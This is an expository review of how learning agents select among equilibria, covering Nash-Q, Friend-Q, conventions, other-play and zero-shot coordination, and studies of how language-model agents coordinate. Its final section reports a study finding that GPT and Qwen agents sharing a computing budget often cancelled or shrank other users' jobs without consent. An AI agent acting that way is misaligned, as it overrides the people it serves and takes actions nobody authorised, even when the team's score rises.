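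In some states the agents found no deterministic equilibrium. They then either took the action with their own highest Q-value, or assumed that the other agent's actions were equally likely and took the action with the best average.

Sync, the harder of the two reported tasks, takes place on a five-by-five grid. Two agents start at random positions and must reach two opposite corners in the same time step. Both receive 100 if they succeed, and the episode fails if either arrives early or they go to the same corner. The paper compares Nash-Q with Friend-Q, with independent learners that treat the other agent as part of the environment, and with a joint controller that chooses both agents' actions.

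| Method | Average reward in Sync |
|---|---|
| Independent learners | 73.3 |
| Joint controller | 71.5 |
| Friend-Q | 5.0 |
| Nash-Q, greedy rule, average fallback | 1.1 |
| Nash-Q, max-sum rule, greedy fallback | 0.85 |
| Nash-Q, greedy rule, greedy fallback | 0.33 |
| Nash-Q, max-sum rule, average fallback | 0.29 |

Nash-Q didn't converge with any of the four combinations. The pattern was similar in the other task, in which agents deliver boxes in a warehouse. The joint controller averaged 9.6, independent learners 8.8, Friend-Q 0.82 and Nash-Q 0.11.

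The gap between Friend-Q and the joint controller is the most informative result, because both use the same update and the agents share the same reward. The joint controller trains one network and picks one joint action, while each Friend-Q agent trains its own network on its own data and picks its own action. The two agents' networks can rank near-tied joint actions differently, as in the calculation with independent errors. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from these different rankings and how much from slower learning. According to the paper, Friend-Q should approach the joint controller with longer training.

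The Nash-Q results are weak evidence for the paper's plausible conclusion that even well-designed tie-breaking rules may not guarantee convergence. The average Q-values of the Nash-Q agents were close to 0 in Sync, although the reward for success was 100. The networks had barely learned that coordination is rewarded, so it mattered little which equilibrium the agents selected. In addition, the paper's Nash-Q update uses both agents' networks. If the agents also had access to both networks when they acted, the max-sum rule would have led them to the same equilibrium, apart from exact ties, so they would have failed for some other reason.

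The paper's explanation is that an agent in the middle of the grid can often move either up or left towards the upper-left corner. That tie should be harmless, since both routes take the same number of steps and the partner doesn't need to know which one the agent takes. A tie over who goes to which corner is more serious, because the agents fail if they both choose the same corner. The game with actions A and B has the same problem. An agreed order of players could solve it, but the paper didn't test one.

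Training in these experiments was also fragile. When two independent learners shared one network instead of training one each, their average reward in Sync fell from 73.3 to 0.0. The paper found no clear cause, but suggested that learning twice from each step, with mirrored data, had disrupted the network's training.

Independent learners did well in Sync and in Greenwald and Hall's first grid game without computing any equilibrium. Each agent learns how much reward its own actions bring given what its partner actually does. If the partner usually goes to the upper-left corner, the agent gets no reward for going there too, so it learns to go to the other corner.

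## What must a counterpart know to predict the agent's choice?

Independent learners coordinate by adapting to their partners during training. An agent that meets a new partner after training has not adapted to it, so it has to predict the partner's action from what it knows about how the partner chooses.

### What a forecast requires

In a stag hunt with two hunting grounds, each of two hunters chooses North, South or Hare. If both hunt stag on the same ground, each gets 4. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0, and one who chooses Hare always gets 3. The game lasts one round, so the Q-values are the payoffs.

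One hunter is an agent that uses Friend-VI. Its highest Q-value is 4, which it gets if both hunters go north or both go south. The agent breaks ties by taking the first tied entry in its table, which lists North before South, so it goes north.

To forecast this, the other hunter needs the agent's values, its friend-or-foe label, its tie-breaking rule and the names or order it gives to the actions. One mistake about any of these is enough to spoil the forecast:

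| Mistaken belief | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Values: hares pay 5 | Hare |
| Label: the agent treats its partner as a foe | Hare |
| Tie-breaking rule: the agent takes the last tied entry | South |
| Names: the agent's table lists the southern ground first | South |

The players' names also matter if the agents have to choose different actions, as in the earlier game where two identical agents both played A.

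A counterpart that knows the game can compute the agent's values by running value iteration. If the agent learned from experience, the counterpart also needs the agent's data, or the training program and its random seed. For example, an agent whose learned estimates are 3.98 for North and 4.01 for South goes south without using its tie-breaking rule.

The counterpart doesn't always need to know the tie-breaking rule or the order of the table. If stags in the south were worth 5, only one joint action would have the highest Q-value, and the counterpart could forecast South without either piece of information.

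### Conventions fixed in advance

A designer can supply the tie-breaking rule and the names before the agents meet. Craig Boutilier proposed a lexicographic order, which Wang and Sandholm describe as the straightforward solution for agents with common interests. It uses an agreed order of players and actions, like the one described earlier, to rank tied joint actions the way a dictionary orders words. On the two hunting grounds, "north, north" comes before "south, south", so both hunters go north.

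In *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, Fulda and Ventura call such a rule a social convention and compare it to driving on the right. They also mention a simpler remedy for designers who control the task, which is to give it only one optimal solution.

A convention takes little effort to apply and works from the first round, but it provides only part of what a forecast requires. The agents still need the same labels, and values close enough that they recognise the same ties. Someone must also impose the convention, and Wang and Sandholm point out that designers are often unable or unwilling to do so.

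### Learning a convention by playing

Agents that meet repeatedly can replace prior agreement with a shared history. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied joint-action learners, which keep a Q-value for every joint action and predict their partner from the same counts as in fictitious play. With two agents, agent 1 values its action a₁ at

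EV(a₁) = Σ P(a₂) Q(a₁, a₂),

where the sum runs over agent 2's actions and P(a₂) is the fraction of past rounds in which agent 2 played a₂.

A Friend-Q agent has the same table but assumes that its partner will help. On the two hunting grounds, if a joint-action learner's partner has gone north in 8 of 10 rounds and hunted hare in the other two, the learner values North at 3.2 and Hare at 3, so it goes north. If the partner had gone north only 7 times, the learner would value North at 2.8 and hunt hare.

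Claus and Boutilier compared joint-action learners with independent learners in a game where two agents each have two actions and earn 10 if they choose the same action. Both kinds coordinated quickly, the joint-action learners only slightly faster. The independent learners reached each of the two equilibria in about half of the 100 trials. Someone who knew the game and the learning algorithm, but not the agents' random choices during learning, could therefore only guess which equilibrium a pair would reach. Once the pair had settled, anyone who had watched a few rounds could predict the next one.

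Agents may also learn a poor equilibrium. In another of Claus and Boutilier's games, two agents have three actions each. They earn 10 if both choose their first action or both choose their third, and 2 if both choose their second. They incur a penalty if one chooses its first and the other its third, and earn 0 otherwise. With a penalty of 100, the first action averages −30 against a partner who is still exploring at random, while the second averages about 0.67. Both agents move to their second action and almost always stay there. The joint-action learners learn that they would earn 10 if both chose their first action, but they don't expect their partner to choose it. Against a random partner, the second action has the highest average whenever the penalty is above 8.

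Wang and Sandholm's optimal adaptive learning avoids bad equilibria by changing the game that the agents use to choose their actions. In each state, the agents build a virtual game that assigns a payoff of 1 to every joint action they currently consider optimal and 0 to the rest. In the penalty game, once the agents have learned the payoffs, coordinating on the second action has a virtual payoff of 0, so they no longer have an incentive to do it.

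To choose among the optimal joint actions, each agent draws a random sample from its memory of recent rounds. Sampling separately helps two agents coordinate when they keep choosing different grounds. Suppose the partner has chosen North in 10 of the last 20 rounds and South in the others. An agent that samples five of these rounds is equally likely to see a majority for either. If the other agent's memory is similar, they choose the same ground half the time, and once their samples point to one successful joint action, they repeat it. According to Bab and Brafman, the proof that the agents reach an optimal equilibrium with probability 1 requires agents that sample k rounds to remember at least k(n + 2), where n is the number of agents.

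Fulda and Ventura propose a simpler mechanism. Each agent chooses its actions at random, and whenever it receives the highest reward it knows of, it raises the probability of the action it just used. Suppose two agents start at 50% for each hunting ground and move halfway towards certainty after a success. One successful hunt in the north raises each agent's probability of going north to 75%, which raises their chance of meeting again from 50% to 62.5%.

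### Friend-Q, optimal adaptive learning and R-max compared

Bab and Brafman tested optimal adaptive learning and R-max on the same two games as Friend-Q: the grid game with 11 optimal equilibria and the game in which two agents move a heavy object. Conventions work well with R-max because it makes no random decisions. If all agents observe the same data and share an order over joint actions, each agent always knows which joint action comes next, even during exploration.

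The table gives the number of runs, out of 100, in which the agents learned an optimal policy when moves always succeeded.

| Method | Grid game | Heavy object |
|---|---|---|
| Friend-Q, shared order | 49 | 0 |
| Friend-Q, shared order and coordinated exploration | 100 | 100 |
| Optimal adaptive learning, uniform exploration | 26 | 0 |
| Optimal adaptive learning, value-based exploration | 49 | 1 |
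| R-max, shared order | 100 | 100 |

With uniform exploration, an exploring agent picks any action with equal probability. With value-based exploration, it favours actions that look better.

Optimal adaptive learning did badly despite its long-run guarantee. In the grid game, pairs of agents that explored uniformly and settled on a second-best route within 250,000 rounds were still using it after ten million. Bab and Brafman couldn't tell whether the agents had the wrong values or whether their memory of past play kept them from switching. In the heavy-object game, the agents almost always settled on the nearer corner, as Friend-Q agents with separate exploration did.

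The ranking changed when the two agents used different algorithms. In versions of the games where moves often failed, optimal adaptive learning paired with Friend-Q averaged 4.7 per step in the grid game, compared with about 5 for identical agents, and 2.3 in the heavy-object game, compared with 3.8. Pairs that included R-max did much worse, because R-max relies on its partner to explore and exploit on the same schedule, which a partner with a different algorithm doesn't do.

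Bab and Brafman therefore recommend R-max to designers who control every agent, and Friend-Q to those whose agents may meet partners with unknown coordination mechanisms. The results support the warning about R-max more strongly than the recommendation of Friend-Q, because the experiments compared only three algorithms and all the agents had the same rewards.

### Coordinating without shared names

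Strangers who meet only once have no shared convention or history. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) asks which learning rule independent designers should agree on if their agents must cooperate in games that nobody knows in advance. The designers can agree on the rule but not on the policies it produces or on names for the actions. This problem is known as zero-shot coordination. Researchers usually test it by comparing how agents perform with the partners they trained with (self-play) and with partners from separate training runs (cross-play).

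Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten levers. Two players each pull one and get a reward only if they choose the same lever. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Friend-Q, like any method that maximises the team's reward in self-play, picks one of the nine. Two players who do this separately match one time in nine and average about 0.11. They would do better with the 0.9 lever, because it's the only one they can both identify without relying on labels.

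Other-play, the learning rule that Hu and colleagues propose, finds this lever automatically. It uses the game's symmetries, which are ways of renaming states, actions and observations that leave the rewards and the rules unchanged. Instead of J(π₁, π₂), the expected return of two policies trained together, it maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where φ is a symmetry chosen at random and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after renaming. Renaming turns a partner that pulls one of the nine equal levers into one that is equally likely to pull any of them, so this policy scores 1/9. No symmetry moves the odd lever, so pulling it scores 0.9. In practice, the program gives each agent its own random renaming of the game in every training episode, and can otherwise use an ordinary learning algorithm.

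For a larger test, Hu and colleagues used Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints about colour or rank. Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so the researchers used these swaps as the symmetries. For each method, they trained 12 agents, using three random seeds for each of four network designs.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
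|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play and card-prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical and do not predict how well the agents will play with partners they did not train with. One standard agent hinted one colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner from another run read it as "play your second card". The card-prediction task, which trains an agent to judge whether each of its cards is playable, helped more than other-play did by itself, so arbitrary colour conventions were only part of the problem.

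Twenty people then played with the best other-play agent, averaging 15.75, and with a leading self-play agent, averaging 9.15. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed only in random seed, so its good cross-play score did not predict its results with people.

### When other-play leaves a tie

Other-play removes the need for shared names, but it can still leave several best policies that don't work together. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a game of two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players gain 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and each then sees which lever the other pulled.

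In the first round, the players can only choose at random, which averages 0. If they matched, they can match again by both repeating their lever or by both switching. If they didn't match, they choose at random again. Either plan averages ½ in total. Other-play can't distinguish the two plans, because each renaming applies to the whole episode, so "the same lever as before" and "the other lever" keep their meaning whatever the levers are called. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always mismatch in the second round after matching in the first, and average −½ in total.

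With ten levers instead of two, the tie disappears, because "the same lever as before" still picks out one lever, while "a different lever" leaves nine to choose from.

In 320 training runs on the two-lever game, other-play learned to repeat in about 51% and to switch in about 49%. Treutlein and colleagues therefore add a tie-breaking step:

1. Each trainer uses other-play to train several policies with different random seeds.
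2. The trainer samples episodes from each policy and rewrites them without names. An agent's first lever becomes 0, and the next different lever it pulls becomes 1. Repeating is then always 0, 0 and switching is always 0, 1.
3. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each rewritten episode into a number. The trainer averages these numbers for each policy and keeps the policy with the highest average.

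The numbers give both trainers the same arbitrary ranking of policies, much as alphabetical order would, and don't measure how good a policy is. To get the same ranking, the trainers must use the same network with the same random weights, which they can do by agreeing on its design and a seed. Each must also train enough policies to find the kind that ranks highest. In the two-lever game, a trainer with K policies misses that kind with probability about (½)ᴷ. With K = 2, two trainers make the same choice 62.5% of the time, for an expected score of 0.125. The measured score was 0.14.

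| Policies per trainer | Cross-play, two-lever game | Cross-play, asymmetric game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain other-play) | −0.03 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 1.97 |

The best possible scores are 0.5 and 2. The asymmetric game adds a third lever and a third round in which only player 1 has a task. This lets the players tell themselves apart, so after a mismatch one can stay and the other can switch. Other-play then leaves a tie over which player should switch, as well as the tie over what to do after a match.

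Treutlein and colleagues proved that other-play with tie-breaking is optimal for trainers who share an algorithm but no common labels. They still consider it an unsatisfactory answer to zero-shot coordination, because the trainers again rely on an arbitrary agreement. They need to agree on less than a list of conventions, since one seed covers many games, but strangers are no more likely to share that seed. The method also doesn't favour repeating over switching, as people would expect, since only 4 of 20 random networks ranked repeating higher.

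The researchers propose a stricter version of the problem, in which designers may share general ideas but not seeds, parameters or code. They admit the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

Both players choose at random in the first round of the two-lever game, so even a counterpart that knows the seed and their policies can't predict which lever they will pull.

### Newer methods and tests

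Other-play requires someone to list the game's symmetries in advance. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn them by interacting with the game. The method also allows renamings that preserve a policy's expected return even if they change some of the game's rules, and this larger set led to significantly better cross-play than the exact symmetries. The result depends heavily on which policies the program uses to learn the symmetries.

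Another approach does not use symmetries. Johannes Forkel and colleagues trained agents with an unusually large bonus for acting randomly, which discourages arbitrary conventions. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method achieved the best cross-play score in Hanabi between agents that differ only in their random seed.

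Benintendi and colleagues argue that removing arbitrary conventions isn't always enough. Two players who must pick the same one of five equivalent cards will match only a fifth of the time if neither has any information about the other's choice. In their method, MATE, each agent sees which parts of the scene its partner's network is attending to and learns to respond, much as people follow each other's gaze. MATE had the highest cross-play score in all three test environments. However, the agents get this signal directly from their partner's network, and a stranger's software may not provide it.

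Most of these tests pair agents that came from the same program. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked whether this makes other-play look better than it is. They built 22 versions of other-play that differed in details such as network type, learning-rate schedule and initial weights, and trained eight agents with each. They kept the 11 versions that did well enough in self-play. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within the margin of error.

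This is encouraging, but one team wrote all the versions and tested them in one environment. The versions also shared a base algorithm, and every partner used other-play. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) treats coordination between agents trained with different algorithms as a separate measure.

### When names carry meaning

Other-play ignores names, but language models can use the meaning of names to coordinate. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal by leaving a light on or off, with no penalty, or give up 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. If Bob is equally likely to read the light either way, signalling averages 0, while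 removing the wall guarantees 5.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that the "natural convention" was "on" for the dog. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it coordinated worse. As Alice, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. Knowing that the partner runs the same model doesn't help if the model has no consistent convention. Newer and more capable models weren't reliably better, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

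Hayler and colleagues also asked models to write programs to play the game. Many of the programs matched the animals to the signals in alphabetical order, but some treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 instead, which reversed the code. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

Meaningful names helped in a different game with two equally good codes. The programs consistently matched A to 1 and C to 2, and cross-play was almost perfect. In a version where the opposite code earned a higher reward, some programs still used the alphabetical one, and cross-play was worse.

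As a remedy, the researchers propose that developers give their models a shared text of general principles, such as avoiding any signal whose meaning could just as well be reversed. Adding such a text to the prompt reduced coordination failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2. But it also made the models too cautious in games where they could have established a convention as they played, and they kept taking the safe option instead.

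## Which equilibrium do present-day agents reach when they share an environment?

Most agents trained today never solve a stage game, so they have no step at which to apply a selection rule. Each agent learns by policy gradient, repeatedly adjusting its policy, usually a neural network, in the direction that raises its own expected reward. The equilibrium that the agents reach depends on their initial policies, how much they explore and how they update.

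### How the starting point decides

In the Stag Hunt from the opening section, two hunters get 4 each if both choose Stag and 2 each if both choose Hare. If they choose differently, the one who chose Hare gets 3 and the other gets 0. If hunter 2 chooses Stag with probability q, hunter 1 averages 4q with Stag and 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q with Hare. Stag is therefore better only if q is above ⅔.

Suppose hunters 1 and 2 choose Stag with probabilities p and q, and each changes its probability at a rate equal to what it would gain by choosing Stag instead of Hare. Then p changes at the rate 3q − 2 and q at the rate 3p − 2, so their sum changes at the rate 3(p + q) − 4. If the sum starts above 4/3, it rises until both hunters always choose Stag. If it starts below 4/3, it falls until both always choose Hare. Hunters who begin by tossing a coin have a sum of 1, so they end up with Hare. The starting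 points that lead to an equilibrium form its basin of attraction. If all starting points are equally likely, the probability of starting in Stag's basin is two ninths, or about 22%.

The hunters settle on Hare because of relative overgeneralisation. An agent judges each action by its average result across all the actions its partner takes, so it avoids its part of the best joint action if that part leads to a bad result when the partner makes a mistake.

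The same problem can make agents leave a good equilibrium they have already found. In Claus and Boutilier's game with a penalty of 100, suppose two agents have settled on a joint action worth 10, but each still picks at random with probability ε. Each agent's action then earns 10 − 40ε on average, because the partner's random choices sometimes trigger the penalty. The safe second action earns 2ε/3 on average. If ε is above about 0.25, the safe action has the higher average, and agents that learn from averages move to it.

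### Methods that steer the selection

In 2022, *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* applied the Friend assumption in deep learning to address relative overgeneralisation. Actor-critic methods train one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate their value. Here the critic estimates Q-values for joint actions, and each actor learns as if its partners will always respond in the way that is best for that actor. In the Stag Hunt, this gives Stag a value of 4 and Hare a value of 3 whatever the partner is currently doing, so both hunters move towards Stag from any starting point.

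Pareto Actor-Critic is designed for no-conflict games, in which the joint policies that are best for one agent are best for all. These include the Stag Hunt but not Chicken. The method reached the best equilibrium in all 21 distinct no-conflict games with two players and two actions, and in three larger games from Claus and Boutilier. It was also the only one of eight algorithms to solve all three of the paper's more complex tasks. But like Friend-Q, it has no way to choose between equilibria that are equally good for everyone.

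Another approach borrows learning rules that game theorists developed for one-shot games. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) uses a critic to learn Q-values and treats them as stage-game payoffs, as Nash-Q does. The agents then follow a rule that includes occasional mistakes, instead of computing an equilibrium. As the mistakes become rarer, the agents spend almost all their time at certain outcomes, which game theorists call stochastically stable.

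One such rule is log-linear learning, in which one agent at a time reconsiders its action and chooses each option with probability proportional to ε^(−r), where r is the option's payoff given what the others are doing and ε is the rate of mistakes. With ε = 0.01, an option whose payoff is 1 higher is 100 times as likely to be chosen.

This rule favours the joint action with the highest potential. The potential is a single function that changes by exactly as much as an agent's own payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action. Not every game has one, but the Stag Hunt does. Its potential is 1 if both hunters choose Stag, 2 if both choose Hare and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.01, the hunters therefore spend 100 times as long at Hare as at Stag. The rule favours the same equilibrium from any starting point, but in this game it is the worse one.

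A different rule is designed to reach the highest total payoff. Each agent is either content or discontent. A content agent nearly always repeats its action, and a discontent one picks at random. After any change, an agent is more likely to be content if its payoff is high. In Chicken, this favours both vehicles swerving, for a total of 12, although that isn't an equilibrium. A third rule selects the deterministic equilibrium with the highest total, but in Chicken the two deterministic equilibria have the same total.

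Zhang and colleagues proved that these rules keep their selection properties in Markov games with a fixed number of steps. However, the guarantees apply in the limit where agents almost never make mistakes, and such agents can take a very long time to leave a bad equilibrium.

*Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) presents a learning method for one-shot games that the same players repeat. Each player forms a belief about how the others play, gives an approximate best reply, and occasionally tests the belief against the actions it has observed. If the test rejects the belief, the player draws a new one at random. Otherwise it still draws a new one with probability ξ^f(u), where ξ is a small number, u is the player's expected payoff, and f is an increasing function that can differ between players. A player is therefore more likely to replace its belief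 when it expects a low payoff, and this dissatisfaction drives the equilibrium selection.

Yang and Wu proved that play then favours the approximate equilibria that maximise the lowest f(u) among the players. In Chicken, suppose ξ = 0.1 and both players use f(u) = u. At the equilibrium worth 7 and 2, the player who gets 2 explores with probability 0.01. At the randomised equilibrium, where both get 4.67, each explores with probability of about 0.00002, so play stays there much longer.

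A player can tilt this process in its own favour by being harder to satisfy than the others. For example, if player 2 switches to f(u) = u + 10, it almost never explores, and only player 1's satisfaction matters. The process then favours the equilibrium that gives 7 to player 1 and 2 to player 2.

An agent can also take into account that its partner is learning. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina et al., 2026) tests an existing algorithm that does this, Meta-MAPG. The algorithm models several future updates by every agent and adds two corrections to the policy gradient. The first accounts for how the agent's current policy affects its own later learning, and the second for how it affects its partner's. When a hunter chooses Stag more often, this raises the partner's expected reward for choosing Stag, so the partner learns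 to choose it too. The second correction includes the hunter's benefit from that learning.

Shcherbinin and colleagues started two hunters from each point on a 21-by-21 grid of policies. Ordinary policy gradient reached the cooperative equilibrium from 27.0% of the points, and Meta-MAPG reached it from 42.6%. The gain came from Meta-MAPG's correction for the partner's learning.

They also tested the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Defecting always earns a higher reward in that round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Methods with the partner correction reached cooperation in 32–37% of runs, compared with 8% for methods without it. Results with neural networks were noisier.

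If the correction stays on, learning can stop at a point that isn't quite an equilibrium of the original game. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore switch it off once the agents have entered the right basin. This made little difference in the Stag Hunt, where the success rate was 42.5% when they switched it off and 41.25% when they left it on.

*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) shows that even the speed of updating can affect which equilibrium agents reach. Its agents estimate new Q-values over a batch of rounds, then move the Q-values they use to choose actions a fraction α of the way towards those estimates. With α = 1, an agent switches to its new best reply immediately. With a small α, it switches sooner if the new estimates favour the other action by a wide margin. Suppose that α = 0.1 and an agent's current Q-values put Defect ahead of Cooperate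 by 1. The agent switches after three batches if every new estimate puts Cooperate ahead by 4, but after seven if every new estimate puts it ahead by only 1. By then its partner may have switched first and changed the agent's best reply.

Martucci and colleagues analysed the Prisoner's Dilemma with players who remember one round. There can be an equilibrium in which both players always defect, and another, called Grim Trigger, in which they cooperate as long as both cooperated in the previous round. The discount factor and the exploration rate determine whether one or both exist. When both exist, lowering the learning rate α doesn't change them, but it enlarges the basin of attraction of whichever one the gaps between Q-values favour. A lower learning rate can therefore promote either cooperation or defection.

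The methods differ in how reliably they select one equilibrium, and all of them assume something about the other learners:

| Method | Same equilibrium in every run? | Assumption about the others |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto Actor-Critic | Usually, if a single one is best for everyone | They want the same outcome and train together |
| Learning rules with rare mistakes | In the long run, apart from ties | They all follow the same rule |
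| Hypothesis testing | In the long run, apart from ties | They all test and revise beliefs in this way |
| Meta-MAPG | No, but the preferred one becomes more likely | They learn by gradient steps that the agent can model |
| Gradual updating | No, it depends on the start and on chance | They use the same algorithm, and best replies by one agent at a time can always lead to an equilibrium |

### Do language models pick the same option without communicating?

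An agent based on a language model usually doesn't update its network during a task, so its choice depends on its earlier training and its prompt. If several options are equally good, it can look for one that stands out to everyone, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested this on 16 models and 301 people. Participants answered 12 open-ended requests, such as naming a city or a colour. One group could give any valid answer, another had to match a partner, and a third had to differ from a partner. The table shows how often two independent answers agreed.

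| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Language models matched each other much more often than people did, even across different models. Much of this agreement came from shared defaults, since two copies of the same model agreed 58% of the time even when they had no reason to. But the models also adapted to the task. They answered 1 only 5.8% of the time when they could name any positive number, but 78.8% of the time when they had to match. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference on average.

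The same similarity is a disadvantage when agents need to do different things, like the two robots at the doorway. One model, Gemma 3 27B, gave matching answers 93% of the time when the answers were supposed to differ. The models could produce enough different answers to avoid such failures, since two copies agreed only 12% of the time when they first listed up to 100 answers and then picked one at random.

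These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the problem persists. In one experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical prompts each chose between two services. Service A could complete six jobs and service B two. When agents know the capacities, the symmetric equilibrium is for each to choose A with probability 0.81, which would complete 7.29 jobs on average. In some runs, all nine agents saw evidence that A was working and chose it, so they completed only six. Each choice was reasonable on its own, but the agents had no way to decide who should use B.

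Models and people also differ in which options they treat as salient. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Models from the same family coordinated better than a mixed group. The mixed group did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but worse on the Nottingham ones. One question listed the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People who had to guess a partner's choice mostly chose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

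More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument and then took the first option on the list. That choice leads to coordination only if both agents see the options in the same order, but Aharon and colleagues had shuffled them. A prompt that placed both partners in the same city and asked for a choice typical of people there improved coordination considerably.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared models from different providers on games that include the Stag Hunt. The models behaved similarly in competitive games but differed in how they cooperated, so models from different providers may aim for different equilibria in a Stag Hunt.

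Another standard test is Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that coordination in this game varied greatly with the model and the language of the prompt. Over ten rounds without communication, GPT-4o agents went from almost never matching to matching moderately often. Llama 4 Maverick agents improved slightly without communication but got slightly worse when they could send messages.

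### Does a temperature of zero make the choice repeatable?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it picks among them. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token, so we might expect the same prompt to produce the same answer every time. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies of a model agreed more often at the lowest available temperature, which helped when they had to match but hurt when they had to differ.

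But temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers, because computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00 and then adds 0.004 again, it gets 1.00 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.01. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that the size of the batch can change the order of addition inside the model. Providers may also replace the model behind a name without telling users.

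Variation is still an issue for current agents. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (November 2026), a study of agents that repair software, lists batching as a source of variation even when a model always takes the most probable token. Some models don't let users choose that setting. For example, *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that users can't set the temperature of GPT-5.

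The effect is largest when the model has no strong preference. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between identical runs and found that the variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A driver model that gives "left" a probability of 99% will therefore keep left every time at temperature zero. If "left" and "right" are almost tied, a rounding difference can change the answer, so temperature zero is least reliable as a tie-breaking rule in these cases.

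A designer who controls the hardware can avoid this nondeterminism. According to *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025), an open model on a local machine can run deterministically if the user also controls the other sources of variation, while a closed model can't, even at temperature zero. *Stochastic CHAOS* describes custom code that gives identical outputs regardless of batching. Even then, outputs are guaranteed to match only when the prompts are identical, and agents with different roles or histories receive different prompts.

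### Teams with shared resources

In realistic tasks, agents can usually communicate, but this doesn't ensure that they coordinate well. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five frontier models in 77 scenarios where several users share a resource. It compared having one agent, the coordinator, serve all the users with giving each user a separate agent that could message the others. The table gives results for two of the models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, as percentages of the best possible outcome.

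| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth environment, where personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings, the coordinator fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

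The computing budget was too small for all the users' jobs, so some agents had to hold back, but nobody had told them which ones. Without messages, teams of Opus 5 agents achieved only 7% of the best outcome, and teams of Sonnet 5 agents only 2%. Agents were also more passive in larger teams. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents acted at least once. In teams of sixteen, only 10% and 25% did. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other agents' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. This usually raised the team's score, but the other users would be unlikely to welcome it.

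The merge queue gives the clearest evidence that the teams lacked a selection rule. Four agents each wanted to merge a code change before a deadline, but there wasn't time for all four changes. The coordinator almost always merged more valuable changes first. The teams merged the more valuable change first in only 19–49% of pairs. Paliskara and colleagues then gave every agent the release manager's priority order and added a team leader who announced that the last change would be dropped. The teams reached 97% with both models, better than the coordinator. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the priority order alone, while Sonnet 5 agents also needed an instruction to drop the last change. These tests used only three scenarios with a few runs each, but the improvement was large.

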